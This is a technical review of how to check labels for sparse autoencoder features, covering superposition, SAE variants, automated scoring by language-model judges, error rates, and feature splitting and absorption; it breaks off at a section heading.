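# Validating concept-level explanations from sparse autoencoders and related methods

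## What a concept-level explanation claims

A concept-level explanation describes the inner state of a neural network in terms that people already use, such as "legal text", "striped belly" or "pleural effusion". At each layer, a network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token of text or patch of an image. The individual numbers rarely mean much on their own, so researchers try to break the vector into parts that do. Much of the work since 2023 uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, or "latent", and fires on only some inputs. An annotator, usually a language model but sometimes a person, looks at those inputs and writes a label for the feature. This label is the explanation, and it can be wrong in several ways.

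Network dissection, an earlier method for vision models, compares the image regions where a single neuron fires with regions that people have outlined and named. To find a concept activation vector, a person collects examples with and without a concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in activation space that separates them. An SAE needs no list of concepts in advance, which makes it attractive but also causes much of the difficulty in checking it.

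### How concepts share an activation

Some neurons respond to one recognisable concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of many more features its own direction if the directions overlap somewhat. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions seem slightly present too. If most features are absent from most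 inputs, overlapping features rarely occur together, and interference stays low.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in small networks with artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. If they do, rare features are the most likely to share dimensions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes. Many of the findings a radiologist cares about are rare.

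### Encoding, decoding and the price of sparsity

Under superposition, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. An SAE tries to recover those directions. In its basic form it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss that training minimises:

f = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder matrix W has m rows, one per feature, with m larger than n, and b is a vector of offsets. The function σ determines which features fire. In the basic version it is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result f holds one value per feature, most of them zero. Column i of the decoder matrix D is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction x̂, and c is a second vector of offsets. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sum of the feature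 values, weighted by λ. Training usually holds each column of D at length 1, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D, without making f any sparser. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, and they often are, but the loss does not refer to human concepts, so training does not guarantee it.

A toy case with two numbers per activation and three features shows the arithmetic. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Use them for both encoding and decoding, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did in an early language-model study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and set both offsets to zero. For x = (3, 0.5), the encoder computes

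d₁ · x = 3

d₂ · x = −1.8 + 0.4 = −1.4

d₃ · x = −1.8 − 0.4 = −2.2

ReLU removes the negative values, so f = (3, 0, 0) and only feature 1 fires. Decoding gives x̂ = 3d₁ = (3, 0). The error is (0, 0.5), or 0.25 when squared. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. Lowering feature 1 from 3 to 2.95 would raise the squared error to 0.2525 but reduce the penalty to 0.295, for a slightly lower loss of 0.5475. The penalty pulls feature values below their best-fitting size, an effect called shrinkage.

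The same toy dictionary also shows interference. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of d₁ and 1 unit of d₂, so that x = (2.4, 0.8). The encoder now computes 2.4, −0.8 and −2.08. Feature 1 fires at 2.4 instead of 3, and feature 2 does not fire although its direction is present. A separately trained encoder could recover this pair exactly, but only by doing worse on another pair. An SAE can therefore miss a concept that the activation contains because a stronger one is also present.

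Later designs mostly change the rule σ, the penalty, or both:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and rely on the penalty for sparsity, with shrinkage as the side effect.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values for each activation and need no penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so that k is only an average; Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw some inputs use a single feature and others more than 80.
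- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each feature, leave values above it untouched, and penalise the number of firings instead of their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together: the first few features must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on.

The Matryoshka design responds to a problem that matters for labels, which is that the pressure for sparsity distorts a dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes three such distortions. In feature splitting, separate features for commas, periods and question marks replace a general feature such as "punctuation mark". In feature composition, two independent concepts merge, so the dictionary contains "red triangle" but neither "red" nor "triangle".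 In feature absorption, the general feature remains but no longer fires on some of its cases. For example, a feature for female names fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature has taken over that case. A label writer who sees only "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" will write "female names" and have no reason to suspect that the feature misses "Lily".

### Five claims in one label

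Consider the sentence "this feature represents pleural effusion". (A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.) A reader might take it to mean any of the following:

1. Label fit: when the feature fires, an effusion is usually present.
2. Coverage: when an effusion is present, the feature usually fires.
3. Stability: if someone trains the SAE again, the same feature reappears.
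4. Causal use: the model's output depends on the feature.
5. Usefulness: a person who knows about the feature does some task better.

An invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a model writes reports on chest X-rays, and feature 2117 of its SAE is labeled "pleural effusion". Radiologists examine 1,000 X-rays and find effusions on 100. Feature 2117 fires on 60 of the 1,000, and 54 of those 60 show an effusion.

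The label fits, since only six firings are wrong, but coverage is poor because the feature misses 46 of the 100 effusions (a sensitivity of 54%). The missed effusions may be small, and another feature, with a label about the lower corners of the lungs, may fire on them instead. If the threshold were lowered so that feature 2117 fired on 400 X-rays, including 97 of the 100 effusions, coverage would be excellent, but about three in four firings would be false.

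Features in trained dictionaries can fire almost only on a concept and still miss many instances of it. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes, at least when it fires strongly, but not on all apostrophes; two other features fire on those in words like "we'll" and "don't". Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well in an earlier automated test, although the feature doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. They describe such explanations as having good recall and poor precision. These terms can mislead because they treat the label as the predictor and the feature's firing as the truth. If the concept is the truth and the feature is the detector, as in a diagnostic test, the label's recall becomes the feature's positive predictive value, and the label's precision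 becomes the feature's sensitivity, which is low when the label is too broad.

A feature can be unstable without failing on either of these counts. Suppose a second training run, from a different random start, produces no counterpart to feature 2117 and instead splits the effusions between a left-sided feature and a right-sided one. The label is still accurate for the first dictionary, but the stronger claim that the model itself has a single feature for effusions on both sides loses support. A feature can also be stable but mislabelled. If it responds to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to remove the fluid, every run may find it and every language model may call it "effusion", because drains and effusions so often appear together. Stability remains a question even with better training methods. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that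 the Matryoshka hierarchy does not guarantee the same features across training runs.

To test causal use, suppose an engineer ablates feature 2117, removing its contribution from the activation, on the 54 X-rays where it fires correctly. If every report still mentions the effusion, the information also reaches the output by another route, and the model does not need this feature. Ablating the drain feature might instead delete the word "effusion" from the reports, which would be a real causal effect of a feature with the wrong name.

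A real study resembles this invented case. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. A language model labelled one feature "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies", and predicting the feature's firings from this label gave an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations. In one report, the finding changed from no effusion to a small one on the left, but the interpretation of a shadow at the base of the lung changed too. Steering with this feature produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of cases. Another feature, which the language model described as the immediate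 notification of findings by telephone, had a slightly higher F1 of 0.86. Steering with it changed more than half of the reports in unrelated ways and almost never in the intended way.

So a high-scoring label does not predict a matching effect on the output. The result is weaker evidence that the model ignores the telephone feature. Bouzid and colleagues list the SAE, the steering method, the labels and the automated judging among the possible causes of the mismatch. Steering also tests what happens when someone increases a feature's activation, not whether the model relies on that feature in ordinary use.

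Whether a feature is useful is separate from the other claims. Feature 2117 could pass every other test and still not help radiologists, because it fires on large effusions that nobody overlooks. A feature that the model doesn't use might help them more if it fires on small effusions that the model's reports leave out. Published claims about usefulness tend to go beyond the evidence. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to a model of chest radiographs and evaluated them with correlations, entropy measures and automatic naming. It presents the work as a step toward "clinically reliable representations". Those measures help assess how closely a feature matches a concept, but testing whether the feature improves clinicians' decisions requires an experiment with clinicians.

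### No list of true features

Researchers can validate a blood test by comparing it with a better test. Validating an SAE in the same way would require a list of the features that the model really has, and nobody has one. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors and that training should produce a dictionary entry close to each of them. Researchers also haven't settled what would belong on the list. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that people can understand, but preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

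This problem doesn't arise with artificial data, because the researchers know which features generated it. In their Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues built 20-dimensional vectors from a known tree of features and trained a standard SAE on them. The SAE's general features failed to activate whenever a more specific one was present, an error that the Matryoshka SAE largely avoided.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench* that researchers studying real models rely on proxies, mainly sparsity and reconstruction fidelity. An SAE can score perfectly on both and still be useless as an explanation. With unlimited features, it could assign a separate one to every activation, so that exactly one feature fires each time and reconstructs the activation perfectly.

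The missing list affects some of the five claims more than others. Radiologists can mark effusions without knowing anything about the model, so label fit and coverage can be measured as far as the annotations can be trusted. Disagreements between a feature and the annotations are harder to interpret. The SAE may have failed to isolate something the model represents, the model may not represent effusions at all, or it may divide X-rays into categories that no textbook uses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as sets of data points and shows that searching for a feature to match a concept can give a different result from searching for a concept to match a feature.

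Low scores are just as ambiguous. In the MAIRA-2 study, 7,500 of the 16,384 features scored below 0.5, the chance level. Some of them may have no meaning that anyone could name. But the language model that wrote the labels was given only text, because Bouzid and colleagues doubted it could read X-rays. A feature that responds to something visible in the image but not mentioned in the text would therefore have scored badly too.

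## Scoring feature labels with a language model

An SAE can have millions of features, far more than people could label and check by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used language models for both tasks on the neurons of GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features the same year. One model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a label. A second model, the judge, receives the label and predicts where the feature fires in other passages. The automated interpretability score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's actual firing.

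### From firings to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It works as follows:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a label writer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. It writes a short description.
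3. Give the judge the description and a mix of other passages, 100 on which the feature fires and 100 on which it is silent.
4. Compare the judge's answers with the recorded firings.

Features that never fire on the sample drop out at the first step, because they can't be labeled or scored. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% dropped out this way. Keeping the test passages separate from those used to write the labels is also hard. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a later version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. That version reused a random seed, so the label writer had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test passages.

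### Four ways to compare

In simulation scoring, the original method, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real strengths a and the predicted strengths p, over all tokens t:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

Suppose the real strengths on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0 and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. Both means are 1.67, the numerator is 63.3 and the denominator is 65.4, so r = 0.97. Missing the weaker firing lowers r by only 0.03, so a label can score well in simulation while describing only the strong firings.

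Detection is an easier task, in which the judge predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. Studies commonly score it with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing passages to which the judge answers yes and the share of silent passages to which it answers no. A judge that answers yes to 45 of 50 firing passages and 10 of 50 silent ones scores ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Some studies instead use the AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random firing passage above a random silent one.

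Fuzzing tests a label at the level of single tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Intervention scoring, the fourth method, looks at what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. Paulo and colleagues let the model continue 30 prompts with and without the amplification, then measure how much more probable the label becomes to a judge that has read the result:

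S = average of [log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

A strong enough push can make any model repeat one word, and such text is trivial to label. The evaluation therefore compares features at a fixed strength, defined as the average KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push.

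| Method | What the judge works on | Statistic | Score without information | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | strength on every token | correlation | 0 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | whole passages | accuracy or AUC | 0.5 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | marked tokens | accuracy or AUC | 0.5 | $676 |
| Intervention | text written under amplification | gain in log probability | 0 | no estimate |

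The costs are estimates by Paulo and colleagues for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 70B as judge.

The methods can give the same label very different scores. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing, because the judge recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but 0.43 in detection, because the label is too vague to identify which passages activate the feature. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of the address the feature fires on.

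### How the choice of passages moves the score

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues scored each label on ten 64-token fragments, five with very strong firings and five chosen at random. Because strong firings are easy to tell from random text, the researchers repeated the test with random fragments only. Scores fell considerably, though SAE features still did better than neurons and other baselines, especially in early layers. But 640 random tokens will rarely include a strong firing except from the most common features, so the researchers expected the random-only test to underestimate the true correlation and kept the mixed set as their main measure.

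Chen splits the simulation score to show what the mixed set adds:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in real firing that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A judge that can identify the active passages, but not which tokens matter, can still raise its score through the second term. On 400 of the GPT-2 neurons that Bills and colleagues published, a predictor given only each passage's true average scored 0.288, while GPT-4, given the labels, scored 0.160. GPT-4 may well have used the labels properly, but a score of that size can't show that it predicted where in a passage a neuron fires.

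Sampling also changes the label itself. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest firings all concern buffers, meaning barriers or chemical solutions. From those passages the label writer produced a definition of "buffer", which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. When it was given passages from the whole range of strengths, its label also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the top passages produced the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests, while a random sample produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored close to chance. Across about 500 features, sampling from all strengths scored slightly higher, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73 for top passages only.

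The choice of silent passages matters at least as much. With random ones, the label "stop" scores close to 1 even for the feature that fires only in phrases like "don't stop", because random text almost never contains the word. If the silent passages all contain "stop" in some other use, the judge wrongly marks them as firing too, and the score drops to 0.5. Detection with random negatives therefore rarely reveals that a label is too broad. It is better at revealing that a label is too narrow. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind delphi, the label says "stop" after "don't" but the feature also fires after "won't". The judge's errors then fall on firing passages, which are part of the test.

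Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of random negatives and suggest using passages on which a similar feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 such passages to 50 random ones. Its two labeling models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, test only each other's labels.

The number of example passages shown to the label writer has a modest effect on scores. Increasing it from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 brought no further gain. The choice of judge has a larger effect, so a score is hard to interpret unless the judge is named. For the same labels, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with Llama 8B as the judge and 0.76 with Llama 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Llama 70B in fuzzing but produced a higher simulation score, 0.33 compared with 0.29.

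### Millions of features, and second thoughts

Labels for the 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, against 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Labels for a smaller SAE with 16,000 features scored 0.73. Neuron labels scored lower, at 0.62, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Human-written labels for 100 features scored no higher than the models' labels in fuzzing or detection, but they did score higher in simulation (0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B). Paulo and colleagues recommended fuzzing and detection, preferably used together, as cheap substitutes for simulation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) later used the pipeline to label and score 540 features for about $50, of which $45 was for scoring.

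Whether a feature would get the same score twice is another matter. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring while changing one choice at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

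| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of firing passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Label-writing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Drawing different passages from the same corpus changed how the features ranked by score. This is barely visible in the averages, since mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But a researcher who picks the ten best-scoring features for closer study may find that they barely overlap with the top ten from another draw. The choice of passages also makes comparisons between SAE designs less reliable. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%.

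These figures come from one judge and at most 267 features per condition, and a low ICC can be partly due to features all scoring about the same. Scores may also change with the corpus for a real reason, such as a feature responding to only one kind of text. Still, the figures weaken the case for fuzzing, whose scores changed even when the label was only paraphrased. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the label writer and at least one measure of stability.

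Chen found a different fault in fuzzing. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and labels, stores test passages cut so that the feature usually fires most strongly on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, scored 0.979 on 500 GPT-2 features, while the language-model judges scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule based only on the number of marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

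These results don't prove that the judges exploited the pattern. The judges rarely followed it on the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer, and Chen could not show that the pattern changes how features rank. One judge, a commercial model called Jev, also passed a cleaner test that used passages cut at random positions. It scored 0.331 in simulation with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen proposes that every published score appear next to the best score achievable without the label.

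### What goes in and what comes out

The labels discussed so far describe a feature's inputs, but some features are easier to describe by their effect. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so a poor input label doesn't always mean the feature is meaningless.

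In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote some labels from the inputs that activate a feature and others from the feature's effect on the model's output. To find that effect, they either listed the vocabulary items closest to the feature's direction or amplified the feature and recorded which tokens became more likely. They then tested every label on both inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one generated with the feature amplified and two with other, randomly chosen features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the label.

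Labels from firing passages generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone.

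Such mismatches may be common. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to write an input label and an output label for each feature and explain how they connect. In one example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The two meanings differed for 70.7% of the features with reliable labels at both ends. This figure relies on model-written labels and covers only features that passed the agent's tests, so it is not an estimate for whole dictionaries. Still, it shows that a phrase like "the label of feature 2117" may be ambiguous unless it specifies whether the label describes the input or the output.

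A feature may need several labels just to describe the inputs that activate it. The buffer feature is one example. Another, from Cunningham and colleagues, fires on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns. GPT-4's label included both parts and scored 0.57, the highest of the five labels they printed. A single score doesn't show whether such a label describes one broad concept or two unrelated ones. Scoring weak and strong firings separately would help. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly are less accurate on weaker firings, which would happen if a second concept appeared there.

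A high input-side score shows that a label lets a particular judge predict when the feature fires on text like the sample, but it is not evidence that the model uses the feature. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, asking whether each neuron fired on all and only the text its label described, and whether it causally affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

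## Reporting how often a labelled feature is wrong

An automated interpretability score mixes the feature's errors with the judge's. If the label names something that people can mark for themselves, researchers can instead treat the feature as a detector of that concept, like a diagnostic test, and count its mistakes. Every input falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
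|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Feature silent | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- Prevalence, (TP + FN) / all inputs, is how common the concept is.
- Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires.
- Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of inputs without the concept on which it stays silent.
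- Positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP), is the share of firings on which the concept is present.
- Negative predictive value (NPV), TN / (TN + FN), is the share of silent inputs that really lack the concept.

Papers on SAEs more often use the terms precision and recall, which swap meanings when the label rather than the feature is the predictor. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which scores features on artificial data with known answers, treats the feature as the detector, so recall is sensitivity and precision is PPV. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an explanation's precision as the share of tokens matching the explanation on which the feature fires. Gao and colleagues report a feature whose explanation, a set of token patterns, has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. As a detector of those patterns, the feature has a sensitivity of 97% and a PPV of 56%.

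### Two features and 10,000 photographs

Suppose bird experts check 10,000 photographs and find a striped belly in 200, and that two features are labelled "striped belly".

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, stripes present | 160 | 80 |
| Silent, stripes present | 40 | 120 |
| Fires, no stripes | 490 | 4 |
| Silent, no stripes | 9,310 | 9,796 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.96% |
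| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 70% |
| PPV | 25% | 95% |
| NPV | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Balanced accuracy, here the average of sensitivity and specificity, makes feature A look good, but only a quarter of its firings are right. It fires on just 5% of the photographs without stripes, but there are 49 times as many of those as photographs with stripes. The general relation is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

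On a test set with 200 striped and 200 unstriped birds, feature A would fire on 160 striped birds and about 10 unstriped ones, for a PPV of 94%. Only the prevalence of striped birds differs between the two cases.

Feature B, by contrast, rarely fires wrongly but misses 60% of the striped bellies. Suppose a detection test uses 50 photographs on which it fires and 50 on which it is silent, and the judge recognises stripes perfectly. About 95% of the firing photographs show stripes, so the judge gets those right. Among the 50 silent ones, the expected number of missed stripes is 50 × 120 / 9,916, or 0.6. The score is about 97%, and more than half of such tests contain no missed case.

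With a perfect judge, this score is the average of PPV and NPV. NPV stays high when a concept is rare, since even a feature that never fired would have an NPV of 98% here. Feature A scores about 62% on the same test, so the test does detect false firings.

Reweighting the sample doesn't make the estimate of feature B's sensitivity reliable. If the 50 silent photographs contain no missed stripes, the estimate is 100%. If they contain one, that photograph represents 198 others and the estimate drops to about 29%. The true figure is 40%. Sampling by whether the feature fires hides misses, so a test of a label also needs examples sampled by concept. For these, someone collects inputs that show the concept, without looking at the feature, and counts how many make it fire.

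### Sampling by concept

The usual tests still sample sequences based on where the feature fires. In SAEBench's label test, Karvonen and colleagues give the judge 14 sequences per feature: two with the strongest firings, two drawn with a preference for strong firings, and ten drawn at random. If a feature had the same error rates as feature B, the ten random sequences would include a missed case in only about one test in nine.

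Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, sampled text by concept. They took features of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had presented as examples earlier that year, including features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude rated text snippets for their relevance to each concept on a scale up to 10, people spot-checked the ratings, and the researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or higher. The features did not fire on any token in most of these snippets. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system, which Claude had rated 10.

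For each concept, other features in the dictionary fired on more of the snippets, but they were often less closely related to the concept. The feature that responded most to brain science seemed to fire on descriptions of experiments with human subjects. Tourist attractions was the only concept for which the researchers found a feature that fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher, and even that feature missed some snippets when they lowered the rating threshold. They warned that a feature may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept".

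Some of these misses may be due to the label, since "brain sciences" is broad and a narrower phrase might have fitted the feature better. The result is still valid as an error rate for the labelled feature, because someone reading the label can't tell whether it is too broad.

A corpus can also lack the examples that would reveal an error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in any other context, the label writer will leave out the condition, and the label will still get a perfect score because no example contradicts it. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of their labels into regular expressions (search patterns for text) and compared the matches with where the features fired. About half of the features reached an F1 of at least 99.5%. The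 rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. This kind of check takes little compute and covers whole corpora, but it only works for labels that describe the wording of a text.

### Why features miss: splitting and absorption

Some concepts get no feature of their own. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the feature that best matched "purple underparts" in a set of bird photographs retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with that trait. The paper attributes this to the training images containing too few such birds for the SAE to learn a dedicated feature.

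More often, several features share a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept that needs no human annotation. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a token and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the model's activations. For each letter, they picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

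None of the SAEs matched the probes. Letter features in SAEs with a low L0 (few features firing at once) tended to be right when they fired but to miss many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but to be wrong more often when they fired.

In one SAE, one feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it is fairly harmless once noticed. Each feature alone has poor sensitivity for "starts with L", but the two together have much higher sensitivity. Chanin and colleagues detected splits by adding features to a probe one at a time and checking whether F1 rose by more than 0.03.

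When features are pooled, though, the group's error rates need to be measured separately. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a group that counts as firing whenever any member fires can be less precise than every one of its members. Suppose two features each fire correctly 80 times and wrongly 20 times, for a PPV of 80%. If they share 70 of their correct firings but none of their wrong ones, the pair fires correctly 90 times and wrongly 40 times, and its PPV is 69%.

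Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for the word "short" contains two directions at right angles, each of size 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. With one feature per direction, both must fire at 1, so the penalty sum is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation by firing once at √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty in a ReLU SAE and uses one of the k places in a TopK SAE instead of two. The general "starts with S" feature then does not fire on "short", although nothing is missing from the reconstruction. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove that both kinds of sparsity favour this outcome whenever the reconstruction is equally good.

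Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with artificial data, as Bussmann and colleagues later did. The SAE recovered all four underlying directions when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only with another.

They then found it in Gemma. Feature 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of that word, fires instead. Its component along the probe's direction is only about a fifth as large as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. Once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the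 letter S from a feature that an annotator would label "short".

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues counted the tokens on which the probe was right, all the letter's main features were silent, and one other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest ablation effect:

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the concept together or where the main feature fires weakly. Karvonen and colleagues included those cases by measuring contributions along the probe's direction. If the main features contribute 3 units and the absorbing ones 1, the absorption score for that token is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. On this measure, larger dictionaries did worse in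 all seven SAE designs, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design. Their automated interpretability scores generally rose with size, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would conclude that the larger dictionaries were better.

Jin and colleagues propose a different penalty, computed over a batch of inputs. It takes the square root of each feature's summed squared firings and adds the results for pairs of features with similar directions. Suppose a general concept occurs in 110 inputs, and a specific one occurs in 10 of these, again with sizes of 1. The penalty is √110 + √10 = 13.7 with separate features and √100 + √20 = 14.5 with absorption. The ordinary penalty is instead lower with absorption, at 114 compared with 120. The new penalty is guaranteed to be higher with absorption only under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined. They report less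 splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction fidelity, but this does not replace measuring a particular feature's misses.

### Measuring sensitivity across whole dictionaries

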